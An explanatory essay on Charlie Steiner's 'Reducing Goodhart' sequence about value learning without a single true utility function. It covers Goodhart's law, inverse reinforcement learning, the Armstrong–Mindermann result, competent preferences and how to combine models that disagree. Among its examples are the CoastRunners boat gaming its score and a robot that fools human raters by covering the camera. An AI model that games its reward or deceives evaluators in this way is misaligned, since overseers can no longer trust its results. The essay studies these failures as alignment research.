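# Charlie Steiner's "Reducing Goodhart": value learning without one true utility function

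## Goodhart's law, value learning and the starting point of the sequence

Charlie Steiner's *Reducing Goodhart* is a sequence of five posts about how an AI system could learn what people want. It first appeared in 2021 on the discussion site LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum, which is for research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. Steiner denies that each person has one true utility function, a rule that scores every possible state of the world by how much that person values it. Much writing on the subject assumes that this function exists and that the AI has to find it. In Steiner's view, preferences belong to the models we use to describe people, and more than one such model can fit the same person. People usually read Goodhart's law as a warning that an AI will miss the true function, but Steiner treats it as a claim about what happens when these models disagree.

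### Goodhart's law

The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. In AI safety, the term is used more broadly to mean that optimising a measure that used to track what you want tends to break the link between the two.

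Steiner's example is a school test. Suppose we want students to get a general education, and a 100-question test tracks this well because students who know more score higher. Someone then changes the schools to raise scores as much as possible. The best way to do this is to teach only the 100 answers. Scores rise but the education gets worse, even though the original correlation was real.

Steiner writes U for the measure and V for what we actually want, and calls V "True Values". The notation comes from the alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant, who in December 2017 sorted the ways U and V diverge into four mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) later treated these mechanisms more formally.

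- Regressional: U equals V plus noise, so whoever picks the highest U also picks lucky noise, and V turns out lower than U suggested.
- Extremal: very high values of U occur only in situations unlike the ordinary ones in which U and V went together.
- Causal: U and V are correlated, but U does not bring V about, so pushing U up directly leaves V where it was.
- Adversarial: someone with another goal learns that U is the target and makes high U coincide with what they want, at the expense of V.

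Drilling students in the 100 answers is a causal failure because it raises the score without educating them. If teachers do it to earn a bonus, it is also an adversarial failure.

The four mechanisms differ considerably in how much harm they do. In the regressional case, if V and the noise both follow bell curves of equal width around zero, the expected V of an option is half its U, so an option that scores 2 is worth 1 on average and one that scores 10 is worth 5. The gap grows with the score, but the option with the highest U still has the highest expected V. This is why Garrabrant regards this mechanism as the mildest of the four, although he also considers it the hardest to avoid.

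Extremal failure can eliminate the gain entirely. In a toy example of Garrabrant's, U and V are correlated bell curves, but only points inside the circle U² + V² = n are possible. If you draw a few points and keep the one with the highest U, its V will probably be good too. With more draws, both improve for a while. With enough draws, the selected point ends up near the edge of the circle where U is √n and V is zero, and zero is the V an average draw would have given. The correlation is the same throughout, but once the search is strong enough, the boundary of what is possible determines which point is selected.

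### Why the law seems to doom value learning

Value learning means building an AI that uses evidence about people to infer what they want, then acts on what it infers. The *Value Learning* page on GreaterWrong, an alternative front end to LessWrong, traces the proposal to Daniel Dewey's 2011 *Learning What to Value*. Dewey wanted to give the agent a pool of possible utility functions instead of just one. The agent would weight each function by its probability given everything it had observed, and choose actions by their expected value across the pool. Rohin Shah's 2018 sequence, also titled *Value Learning*, uses the term "ambitious value learning" for the aim of giving the AI the correct utility function.

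Whatever the AI learns is itself a proxy, an estimate U based on a finite amount of behaviour. When the AI searches a very large set of plans for the one with the highest U, plans that U overrates have an advantage over plans that it rates correctly. A capable AI can also bring about states of the world on which nobody's past behaviour gives any evidence, and there U is mostly extrapolation. More data makes U more accurate in the situations the data cover, but the search may end up outside them. Dewey's pool does not solve this problem either, because until new evidence changes the weights, maximising expected value over many functions is the same as maximising their weighted average, which is also a proxy.

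Steiner summarises the argument in the last post of the sequence, *Goodhart: Endgame*. Even if the learned proxy is very close to True Values, optimising it will probably drive the world into states where the two diverge. Human values become a "nigh-infinitely hard target to hit", missing it is bad, and the whole project looks hopeless. The argument is strong if True Values, V, exist.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

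The best-known technical method for obtaining U is inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and looks for behaviour that collects a lot of reward. IRL runs the other way: it starts from behaviour and infers the reward function. For that it needs an assumption about how the one follows from the other, and the usual assumption, as Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, point out, is that the person acts approximately optimally. In its most common form it reads:

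P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

P(action) is the probability that the person takes the action. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so each term must be divided by the sum over all available actions to get actual probabilities. The exponential function, exp, turns differences in value into ratios of probability. The value of an action is the total reward the person can expect after taking it and choosing optimally afterwards, with later rewards usually counting for less. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero, the choice is random, and as β goes to infinity, the choice becomes perfectly optimal, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains. If one action is worth 1 and the other 0, a person with β = 1 takes the better one 73% of the time, and a person with β = 5 more than 99% of the time. Researchers call this noisy or Boltzmann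 rationality, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes it as the standard model of human decisions.

The formula allows for mistakes, but only random ones. Suppose a man means to go to bed at eleven but stays up until one, thirty nights in a row. One hypothesis is that staying up is worth one unit more to him than sleep, and another is that it is worth one unit less. With β = 1, each night multiplies the odds in favour of the first by e, about 2.7, so thirty nights turn even odds into roughly ten trillion to one. An AI that relies on the formula will conclude that he prefers staying up to sleeping, even if he says otherwise.

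### The Armstrong–Mindermann result

Observation alone is not enough for the obvious fix, which is to have the AI learn the person's biases along with their rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into two parts. The reward function R represents what the person wants, and the planner p represents how the person acts on those wants, including biases and mistakes. Formally, the planner is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, which specifies what the person does in every situation. To make the problem as easy as possible, they assume the AI knows the person's policy perfectly. A planner and reward function are compatible with the person if the planner, given that reward function, produces exactly that policy. The AI has to choose among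 the compatible pairs.

Suppose Mira takes the bus when it rains and walks when it is dry, without exception. Three very different accounts of her fit.

| Planner | Reward function | Rain: bus / walk | Dry: bus / walk | How the planner chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | R | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Takes the highest reward | Bus in rain, walks when dry |
| Perfectly anti-rational | −R | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | Takes the lowest reward | Bus in rain, walks when dry |
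| Fixed habit | Zero | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Checks the weather, ignores reward | Bus in rain, walks when dry |

An AI that believes the first row will help Mira catch her bus, while one that believes the second will try to get her out into the rain, because it thinks she has always wanted to get soaked and has always failed. The third row gives an AI no goal to pursue. Watching Mira for another ten years would not show which row is right, because all three make the same predictions.

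There are other candidates too. Any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores its input and always produces Mira's behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann draw a consequence for the AI's own conduct from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals. Whatever policy the AI adopts, there is some reward function on which it falls short of the best achievable result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

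IRL researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Some are harmless. For instance, doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is optimal. More varied data can resolve others. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 proof that two sufficiently different environments are enough to determine the rewards up to a constant. That proof requires a known link between reward and behaviour. When the planner is also unknown, a new environment may not help, because an anti-rational planner with reward −R behaves the same as a rational planner with reward R in every environment.

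Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest pair doesn't solve this problem, although scientists use simplicity to choose among the endless theories that fit any set of data. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Running the planner on the reward yields the policy, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the policy. Suppose the policy takes a million bits. Each of the three accounts in the table then takes a million bits plus a few lines of code, which is about as short as any account can be. A sensible account of a real person has to contain the policy and also mark which parts of it are mistakes, and how large they are. If those notes take ten thousand more bits, the sensible account is longer than the other three, so the simplicity rule rejects it. Flipping the sign of both planner and reward in any sensible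 account also produces its exact opposite, which is only two minus signs longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, for any programming language in which a few basic operations are short, the degenerate accounts are close to the minimum complexity and the sign-flipped account is about as simple as the original. They only conjecture that the sensible account is longer, though they argue for this in some detail. For example, people will pay more or less for goods depending on the last digits of their own social security number, and a full account of a person would have to state how strong this effect is for chocolate and for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, between cultures and even with themselves when the questions come in a different order, so behaviour alone does not determine which choices are irrational. But the proved part is enough to rule out simplicity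 as a guide, because an AI cannot use it to choose between R and −R.

Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* presents the result in plain language. A reader objected in the comments that he had picked up a kitchen knife that morning and made a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself, which he thought ruled out both the anti-rational account and the indifferent one. Armstrong replied that any particular reward function is easy to rule out, but that a great many others simpler than the right one remain, and that adding enough clear examples amounts to writing the right one by hand. The reader still thought that a few such tests would rule out most of the harmful candidates, and he may be right. But the test works only because everyone already knows that people do not want to be stabbed. Making a sandwich does not establish this, since it fits the anti-rational account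 equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann call such background knowledge a normative assumption. They claim that value learning needs some of these assumptions, and that people must share a set of them, or they would not agree as often as they do about what others want.

Examining how a person's brain works helps less than one might hope in identifying what they want. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet at poker either because she wants the money or because she wants to flatter her opponent by letting him win. One could tell which from her code if it contained a variable for the chance of winning, estimated from the cards in one case and from the opponent's manner in the other. But one would already have to know what the variables stood for, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled.

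Later researchers have accepted the result and looked for ways to supply what is missing. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks with known rewards and using it to learn how behaviour relates to reward. This is sensible when somebody can state the rewards, but nobody can do that for a person's values as a whole.

### The five posts

Armstrong and Mindermann still write of a "true decomposition" that the AI fails to identify. Steiner cites Armstrong's posts when he rejects V, but he goes further and drops the idea that there is a true decomposition. He came to this view through a failed draft about AI designs that evade Goodhart's law. While writing it, he became convinced that this framing led to "talking complete nonsense".

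*Introduction to Reducing Goodhart* appeared on 26 August 2021. *Competent Preferences*, on how people attribute wants to one another, followed on 2 September, and *Goodhart Ethology*, which surveys machine-learning methods and how they go wrong, on 17 September. GreaterWrong dates *Models Modeling Models*, which restates the law, to 2 November and *Goodhart: Endgame*, which contains the summary and the unsolved problems, to 19 November. In the first post, Steiner names as funders CEEALAR, a residential centre in Blackpool, England, that houses people who work on such questions, and the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker in the effective altruism movement.

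On 20 August 2022 Steiner announced a "very thorough edit-slash-rewrite" of the whole sequence. The rewritten posts replaced the originals at the same addresses and kept the old dates and comments, so some comments now refer to text that is gone. For example, one reader of the first post objects to a list of five choices that any inference of preferences depends on. The current text replaces the list with two questions, about which atoms count as part of a person and what to do when the person says different things at different times.

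Steiner intends the title "Reducing Goodhart" in two senses. One is lessening Goodhart's effects, so that fewer AI systems do things we do not want. The other is philosophical reduction, explaining how the law arises from the physical facts about people and the machines that model them.

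## Preferences as parts of models of a person

### The argument against True Values

Steiner starts from the premise that people are physical systems. A person is a collection of atoms that behaves like an agent only within a narrow band of temperatures and pressures. The brain does not store a number for each possible state of the universe, and Steiner writes that even if it did, we would need some reason to call those numbers a utility function.

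Anyone who wants to infer values from such a system therefore has to decide which atoms count as part of the person, and what to do when the person says one thing on Monday and another on Friday. Different choices can give different values from the same observations, and according to Steiner, the physical facts don't make any one set of choices correct. If so, there is no unique V. In *Goodhart: Endgame* he says that even the exact state of his brain would leave room for different inferences about what he wants.

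Steiner's test case is a reluctant heroin addict. Suppose a man buys heroin every day and says every day that he wishes he didn't. One observer concludes that he wants heroin and feels guilty about it. Another concludes that he doesn't want heroin and that the addiction overrides him. They can agree about everything he does and says, and about every brain scan, and still disagree about what he wants. An AI might help him find a dealer if it adopts the first account and a clinic if it adopts the second. Steiner goes beyond Armstrong and Mindermann in holding that neither account has to be the true one.

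This last step is the weakest part of the argument, because Steiner mostly asserts it. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) defends a related claim, that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent. (The intentional stance is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting something by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires.) Gordon Seidoh Worley replied that the same goes for any claim that X is Y. If he is right, the claim is hard to dispute but not very useful, since it would apply equally to tables, where it causes no practical trouble. Steiner needs the stronger claim that reasonable descriptions of a person conflict on things that matter. The addict is a good example, but we can't tell from one example how common such cases are.

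Steiner challenges people who are still looking for True Values to explain how their favourite procedure models humans, why that is a good way to model them, and how it compares with reasonable alternatives. This puts the burden of proof on them, but it would not persuade a committed hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure has value and that a procedure is good if it measures pleasure.

### Objections from readers

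One reader of the original first post thought that Steiner had shown less than he claimed. The reader considered it trivially true that no simple model of a person as an agent predicts that person perfectly. The interesting claim would be that no such model is even close to good enough, but Steiner had only given reasons why a good model is hard to find. Steiner replied that he was mainly opposing the naive picture in which we compare an AI's results with a known utility function, and he conceded that he needed to state his claim more clearly.

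Steiner only needs two good models of the addict to disagree about whether he wants heroin. He does not need to show that every model is bad, so his argument can stand even though the reader was right that a thing can exist and be hard to find.

Another reader suggested that people have coherent preferences within each environment, plus preferences about which environment to be in. A person might want apples in the world of his ancestors, Doritos today and simulated food in some transhuman future. An AI would only have to check which environment he is in and give him what he wants there, or move him to the environment he likes best. Steiner replied that people's choices are not coherent even within a single environment. If we build a person's utility function from smaller, local ones, at some level we have to infer those directly from what the person does. Unless people act like rational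 maximisers at that level, we face the original problem again. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) gives Steiner some support by citing consumer research, which suggests that people in new contexts usually form their preferences by reflecting rather than having them beforehand. That research mostly doesn't apply to familiar choices, such as apples or Doritos.

The first reader also argued that dropping V makes things worse for value learning. Goodhart's law works as an impossibility result, and such a result is stronger the more favorable the conditions it assumes. If an AI fails even when True Values exist, it will hardly do better when they don't. Steiner answers, most clearly in the last post, that the AI no longer has to hit a single point and can succeed by landing anywhere in a "fuzzy blob of values that can be imputed to us". That makes the target bigger,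 but the AI can now also fail in a new way, by describing a person accurately in terms that the person would reject.

### Competent preferences

If there is no true utility function V, we need to explain why talking about what people want works so well. Steiner approaches this by asking how we know about Goodhart's law. Dolphin trainers once rewarded their animals with fish for each piece of trash they removed from the pool, and the dolphins learned to hoard trash and tear it up so that they could deliver it bit by bit. Anyone who hears this story immediately builds a small model of the trash, the deliveries and the fish, in which the trainers want a clean pool and the dolphins want fish. This lets us recognise the failure without knowing how the trainers would rank every possible state of the universe.

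Steiner calls a preference competent if assuming it greatly improves predictions of a person's behaviour, relative to the complexity it adds to the model. Suppose a man says he prefers two bananas to one. The preference is competent if assuming it lets us predict him reliably across many situations, especially ones he is likely to face. It is incompetent, and his statement counts for little, if his answer changes with the wording of the question or the order of the arguments, if similar people disagree with him, and if assuming the preference does not help explain his other preferences.

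One way to measure this, Steiner suggests, is to score a whole model of a person:

competence = bits of predictive usefulness − bits of model complexity

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Without any model, each choice between one banana and two leaves us with one bit of uncertainty. A model that predicts the choice correctly 90% of the time reduces this to about 0.47 bits, so it saves 0.53 bits per choice. The table compares two models of the same man, using invented numbers.

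| Model | Right predictions | Bits to state the model | Competence over 1,000 choices | Competence over 10,000 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse: he prefers two bananas to one | 90% | 50 | 531 − 50 = 481 | 5,310 − 50 = 5,260 |
| Detailed: also tracks his hunger, his last meal and how much he is carrying | 95% | 400 | 714 − 400 = 314 | 7,136 − 400 = 6,736 |

With 1,000 choices the coarse model wins, but the detailed one overtakes it after about 1,900. The ranking therefore depends on the timescale, which Steiner leaves open, and on the language used to write the models. If another language could state the detailed model in 200 fewer bits, that model would score 514 and win with 1,000 choices too. Steiner acknowledges that the ranking is fixed except for a finite reshuffling of this kind.

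A larger problem with the score is that a chemical simulation of the man might predict him very well and contain no preferences at all. Steiner therefore admits only agent-shaped models, which describe a person as something with beliefs, goals and available actions. The actions also have to be humanly available. Some sequence of movements that Steiner could physically make would cure cancer, but his failure to make them doesn't mean he prefers cancer. He calls the definition of this set of models "somewhat magical", meaning that he thinks it should be possible to give one but doesn't know how. The definition has to exclude Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational planner, because that planner scores almost the same as the rational one.

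Steiner expressed a similar doubt in an earlier post, *The Artificial Intentional Stance*. He was sceptical that training an AI for predictive power under constraints would make it see people the way people do, since even humans' own psychological models have changed over history. Competence, which he presents in the sequence as a stepping stone, is very close to predictive power under constraints.

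Some evidence suggests that short descriptions of a person's values can predict a lot. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) compressed examples of people's ratings into brief texts about their underlying values. The texts kept more than 70% of the information useful for predicting ratings, and they predicted ratings better than demographic data did. This makes the trade-off between prediction and complexity look workable, at least for ratings, although a different text might have described the same person equally well.

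Steiner compares competent preferences to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. The law is not fundamental physics and fails under extreme conditions, but it is very useful within its range. Likewise, a preference for two bananas can describe part of a person's behaviour well without belonging to a complete theory of that person.

Competence is also different from importance. Someone may care deeply about a value they are still vague about, and be perfectly consistent about something trivial such as bananas. Steiner thinks the two can differ only so far, because a preference that is useless for predicting a person can hardly be very important. That seems too strict for rare situations. A woman who would hide her neighbours from the secret police may never have to, and then her willingness predicts almost nothing she does. Steiner could reply that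 a good model covers situations she might face as well as those she does, but then someone has to decide which situations to include.

### Dancing and the taste of sugar

Even the verb "like" draws on different models. When Steiner says that he likes dancing, he has in mind a model in which a day consists of activities, such as playing computer games or taking the bus. When he says that he likes tasting sugar, the model consists of short sensations, such as feeling sandpaper or stretching his back, and contains little beyond his body and what touches it. In another early post, *The AI is the model*, he notes that the choice of abstraction for one concept affects the choice for others. To understand "Charlie wants to go to the gym", an AI needs a concept of Charlie, as well as concepts of going and of gyms that fit the way Charlie thinks.

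Steiner pictures around ten thousand models of a person, most of them overlapping, rather than a neat hierarchy from sensations to life plans. He gave this number in reply to a reader who compared the models to subagents, saying that people usually imagine only a couple of dozen distinct subagents. He also doesn't want the AI to settle for the most detailed model, because in the limit, such a model would imply that whatever a person did is what they wanted, or that people want to obey the laws of physics.

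The two likes can conflict. An AI that considered only the sensations might keep Steiner at home eating sugar forever, never dancing again. He thinks this would obviously be bad, but no preference within the sensation model accounts for that judgment. One can explain it as a rule for balancing the two models, or as a preference in a third model that contains both.

### What competent preferences can explain

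Steiner wants to be able to call an AI's behaviour bad without comparing it to True Values. This is easy in the dolphin case, because we predict the trainers far better by assuming they want a clean pool than by assuming they want one full of small scraps of trash. Steiner calls such a preference one-sided, because no opposing preference is a serious competitor.

OpenAI trained an AI to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and the AI learned to drive in a circle picking up the same three power-ups, crashing and on fire, without ever finishing the race. The programmers' choice of the score as the reward is some evidence that they wanted this, but a model in which they wanted the boat to win and misjudged what the training would do explains much more of their behaviour. A preference can therefore be competent even if the person sometimes acts against it, or if it is never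 satisfied. When a reader asked what it would mean to violate a competent preference, Steiner replied that someone who has only ever got one banana may still competently prefer two, if that preference helps explain how they have reacted to their life.

Preferences that conflict are harder to handle. Someone may want to eat bacon and also want to stay slim, and both preferences help to predict what they do. If an AI raised an alarm whenever it violated a competent preference, it would raise one constantly, because every possible future violates some of them, so only one-sided preferences, those without a competent preference opposing them, can serve as an alarm.

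An AI that learns from human ratings can go wrong in a different way. If people press a "like" button when they approve of something, an AI trained to predict the presses may learn that good things are whatever gets the button pressed. If it is capable enough, it may then get the button pressed whether or not people like the result. This happened on a small scale in an experiment that Steiner cites, where people tried to train a robot to pick up a ball and it fooled them by putting its hand between the camera and the ball. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) raises a milder version of this worry about today's assistants, which can appear safe and aligned while still being optimised for short-term engagement.

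Steiner would fix this by having the AI model people as fallible agents with beliefs and desires. It can then represent the difference between a good outcome and one that people merely rate as good. He admits that this model will be worse at predicting the button. So here too, prediction alone favours the wrong model, and the requirement that models be agent-shaped has to rule it out.

### Where people cannot judge

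The concept of competent preferences fails when an AI produces something that people are not competent to evaluate. Steiner imagines a system that learns from ratings of past events and then designs a new one. Its best-rated plan is so strange that people no longer react to it like agents who know what they want. Similar people disagree about it, and trivial influences change their minds. By construction, nobody has a competent preference against the plan, yet most of us would still feel that something had gone wrong.

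A more serious case is destructive uploading, in which a machine destroys a person's brain while scanning it and then runs the person as software. Your view of whether this is good for you may depend on the order in which you have read certain books. If an AI recommended it, our opinion would probably depend less on the proposal than on how far we trusted the AI. Relying on trust isn't unreasonable in itself. Steiner competently prefers to win at chess, but Garry Kasparov could propose a plan that Steiner couldn't evaluate.

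Steiner uses meta-preferences, which are preferences about how one's preferences are inferred, modelled or reconciled, to explain what makes an AI trustworthy even when we can't check it. He has ruled out defining a trustworthy AI as one that fulfils our True Values. On his account, we distrust the strange plan because we doubt that the AI reached it by reasoning about us in a way we would accept. He also gives the example of an AI that settles every evenly balanced moral question by choosing whichever answer leads to more paperclips. Each answer might be defensible on its own, but almost everyone would object to the method.

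### Meta-preferences and their circularity

Meta-preferences are the same kind of thing as other preferences, and no deeper. In a short talk, *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, Steiner gives three things it could mean for a smoker to want to quit. She might take a pill that stopped her smoking. She might have certain feelings and ways of talking. Or, if someone were training a very powerful AI, she might try to change its code so that it did not count smoking among her real preferences. He thinks these share a pattern but no essence. An AI would have to infer her meta-preferences from her words and actions, like any other preference, and they can be vague or contradict one another.

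The resulting problem is circular. The AI needs a model of a person to learn what the person wants. It should consult the person's meta-preferences to choose that model, but it already needs a model to learn them. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner calls this self-reference acceptable. He had earlier considered having the AI look for a model whose own meta-preferences endorse that same model, or having it stop after a few rounds, much as people do in conversation. For example, a driver who flashes his headlights to tell you to check yours relies on you to guess what he expects you to guess, but people don't usually take this reasoning much further. Steiner was not confident in either approach. He suspected that, with meta-preferences, each further round makes the model larger and the process does not converge.

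The example of the addict shows what may go wrong even if the process does settle. Suppose an AI starts by taking what people say seriously. It learns that the addict wants it to disregard his craving, does so, and finds its approach confirmed. Another AI starts by trusting actions over words. It dismisses his complaints, concludes that he wants heroin, and also finds its approach confirmed. Both AIs are consistent, so the result depends on the starting point, which somebody has to choose on other grounds.

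Steiner accepts this dependence, up to a point. An AI has to begin with some idea of whose values it is learning, such as those of humans rather than evolution. In the talk, he compares a person who keeps revising their own preferences to water running downhill. The water may collect in a nearby lake, which stands for someone still recognisably human and perhaps a little more consistent. Or it may run to the ocean, where many different people would end up the same and nothing of the original person remains. On this analogy, changes that stay close to the start seem preferable, but real changes may come in sudden jumps, which makes "close" hard to define. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo thought the analogy could still work with jumps, and that a single jump might even count as a short distance. Steiner mostly agreed about the jumps but replied that distance was exactly the problem.

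### Can language models act on meta-preferences?

In the fourth post, as rewritten in 2022, Steiner doubts that a language model could use meta-preferences even if it knew them. He writes that language models are good at stating meta-preferences, but that it is hard for one to change how it models a person based on that person's description of how they want to be modelled.

Developers now write such descriptions themselves. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to interpret people. Claude should consider what users ask for, their deeper goals and their unstated standards, as well as their autonomy and long-term wellbeing. Anthropic uses the text in training and reports that it directly shapes Claude's behaviour, though not always as intended. Steiner's doubt concerned a person telling the system how to understand them,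 and this only partly answers it because Anthropic chooses the description and applies it before any user arrives.

Language models can use a description of someone's values. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, changing the description changed the predicted ratings in ways that matched its meaning. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) built value profiles for 22 demographic groups from 5% of a survey dataset, and on most dimensions these predicted each group's answers better than the group's name alone. But *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) found that even capable models became markedly worse at following preferences as conversations grew longer and users expressed their preferences less directly. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that preferences inferred from language models' choices described their actions much better than the preferences they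 stated. A model may therefore correctly repeat how you want it to understand you without changing how it understands you.

*Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) describes the nearest thing to a working example, though it is narrow. Its system learns how people want it to ask about their preferences, which is a meta-preference. Three participants broadly recognised the profiles it had learned, but their explanations revealed things their behaviour had not. One of them acted on only about half of the marks the system showed her but still wanted all of them. A system that went by her actions alone might have removed the marks she did not act on.

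People can also change some of what a language model assumes about them. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 dashboard that reads a chatbot's internal estimates of its user's age, gender, education and social status, and lets the user alter them. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) proposes extending this to preferences and goals, but as of November 2026 that is still a proposal. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (2026) points out that users can correct individual inferences but cannot reshape how a system combines them into an interpretation of who they are. The addict can tell an assistant that he wants to quit, and it may well help him, but he has no reliable way to stop it from counting his purchases as evidence of what he wants.

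## Goodhart's law as disagreement between models

If an AI works hard to satisfy one model of the heroin addict, the result can be disastrous according to the other. In *Models Modeling Models*, Steiner argues that Goodhart's law in value learning comes down to such conflicts between models, and that we can describe them without referring to True Values.

### Absolute and Relative Goodhart

Steiner calls the usual picture Absolute Goodhart because it compares a proxy with a fixed standard, V. His own version, Relative Goodhart, replaces the proxy with one model of a person's values and V with other models of the same person, especially those that come naturally when we reason in words. In this version, optimising one model tends to break its agreement with other reasonable ones. Steiner credits Armstrong with a shorter formulation, that Goodhart's law is model splintering (the failure of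 a goal's concepts to fit the world) applied to values.

Applying the same substitution to Garrabrant's four mechanisms gives four ways for models to disagree. Suppose an AI plans a man's dinners using two models of his tastes. The order model is based on what he orders in restaurants, and the talk model on what he says about his meals afterwards. The two models mostly agree on ordinary evenings.

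- Regressional: the dinner with the highest score in the order model owes part of that score to the model's own quirks, so the talk model rates it lower.
- Extremal: the order model's favourite is three kilos of fried cheese. He has never eaten anything like it, so nothing in his past made the two models agree about it.
- Causal: he orders dessert when he is out with friends, and he enjoys those evenings. If the AI serves him dessert alone, the order model's score rises and the talk model's does not.
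- Adversarial: a restaurant chain learns that the AI goes by orders and uses discounts to get him to order its most profitable dishes, which he then complains about.

Steiner adds that the regressional case includes a pull towards options that the models score very differently, because at least one model is likely to give such an option a very high score.

Often the restatement changes nothing. Every reasonable model of the CoastRunners programmers implies that they don't want the burning boat, so speaking as if they had True Values does no harm. The restatement matters when people can't picture the whole situation. They can survey every position in tic-tac-toe, but they can apply their preferences only to small parts or simple properties of a galaxy, and these preferences conflict in ways that never come up in tic-tac-toe.

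### The domain of validity

Steiner thinks people have a meta-preference for keeping the world in the range where their preferences still work. He calls this range the domain of validity and considers two ways to define it. One is to attach a warning to a model, such as a note that Newton's mechanics fails above a tenth of the speed of light. This is simple, but clumsy in abstract arguments. The other is to hold many models and take the domain to be wherever they broadly agree, trusting them less as they agree less.

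A situation lies outside the domain if two models disagree about what the person wants, even if both predict the same behaviour.

In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner says that outside the domain where models of human preferences agree, there is no indescribable heaven, only the breakdown of the notion of human preferences. This seems too quick, because reasonable models of a farmer in 1300 might have disagreed about whether he would want to live in a modern city, yet people who live in one still have preferences. Steiner could reply that people got there gradually and revised their understanding of themselves as they went. If so, the AI's job is to let the domain grow at a pace people can follow, which is harder than staying inside it.

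### Combining models that disagree

Steiner uses a meal to explain why an AI would leave the domain. Suppose the AI has ten models of your taste in food. Nine rate a strange meal 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it 1,000 out of 10. The table adds an ordinary meal that all ten rate 7.

| Rule for combining the ratings | Strange meal | Ordinary meal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 101.8 | 7 | Strange |
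| Median | 2 | 7 | Ordinary |
| Minimum | 2 | 7 | Ordinary |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | about −198 | 7 | Ordinary |

Steiner favours rules that give more weight to pessimistic answers or penalise disagreement, but he doesn't pick one. Each has a weakness. Suppose nine models rate a new dish 9 and the tenth, the only one that accounts for your peanut allergy, rates it −1,000. If the median rating decides, you are served the dish. Using the minimum protects you, but then a single model that rates everything unfamiliar at zero can block every new dish.

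Several of these rules turn out to be versions of the same formula, as Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show. Written for the meals, it is:

score = −t × log(mean of exp(−rating / t))

Here t is a positive number that sets how far high ratings can make up for low ones. As t grows, the score approaches the mean, and as t shrinks towards zero, it approaches the minimum. For large t, it is roughly the mean minus a multiple of the variance (the standard deviation squared). With t = 1 the strange meal scores 2.1, and it scores higher than the ordinary meal only when t exceeds about 47. Somebody has to choose t, and on Steiner's account that choice should follow people's meta-preferences.

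He thinks this sort of caution would make no sense if one of the ten models were true and we merely didn't know which. We would then give each model a probability of being true, say one in ten, update those probabilities on evidence, and average the ratings. The strange meal would be a bet with a one in ten chance of an outcome worth 1,000, and it would make sense to take it because the ratings already measure how much you value each outcome. But if no model is the true one, you get a meal that one model of you rates as superb and nine rate as poor, and no later discovery will show that the one was right.

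### The optimizer's curse

People who believe in True Values also have a reason to be cautious. In *Goodhart Ethology*, Steiner imagined an AI that fits a curve to people's ratings of different actions and picks the action with the highest predicted rating. He wrote that it would predictably mess up because of the optimizer's curse, which is that the highest of many noisy estimates is probably an overestimate. A reader objected in the comments that this doesn't make it the wrong choice if all the estimates are equally noisy. Steiner agreed, but replied that the noise in curve fitting is unequal. Curves that fit the data agree near the data points and diverge far from them, so an AI that corrects for the curse would stay close to the data.

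For example, suppose the true values of meals follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. The AI estimates a familiar meal at 7, with a typical error of 1, and an unfamiliar one at 9, with a typical error of 3. Once it allows for these errors, its best guesses are 6 for the familiar meal and 5.4 for the unfamiliar one. An AI that believes in V and maximises its expected value will therefore serve the familiar meal. It would also give very little weight to a model that rates any meal at 1,000.

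So Steiner goes too far when he writes that talk of domains of validity would be invalid if one model were true. The two views differ instead over what more evidence can do. For someone who believes in V, enough evidence about the unfamiliar meal removes the reason for caution, while on Steiner's view two models can fit all the evidence and still disagree about the meal.

### Which models to compare

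Steiner's main argument for Relative Goodhart is that it makes the problem solvable. An AI can't check its model against True Values it doesn't know, but when it compares models with each other, "nothing there is unknowable". This is right for a fixed list of models with ratings on a common scale, because the AI can compute where they disagree, but drawing up that list is the difficult part.

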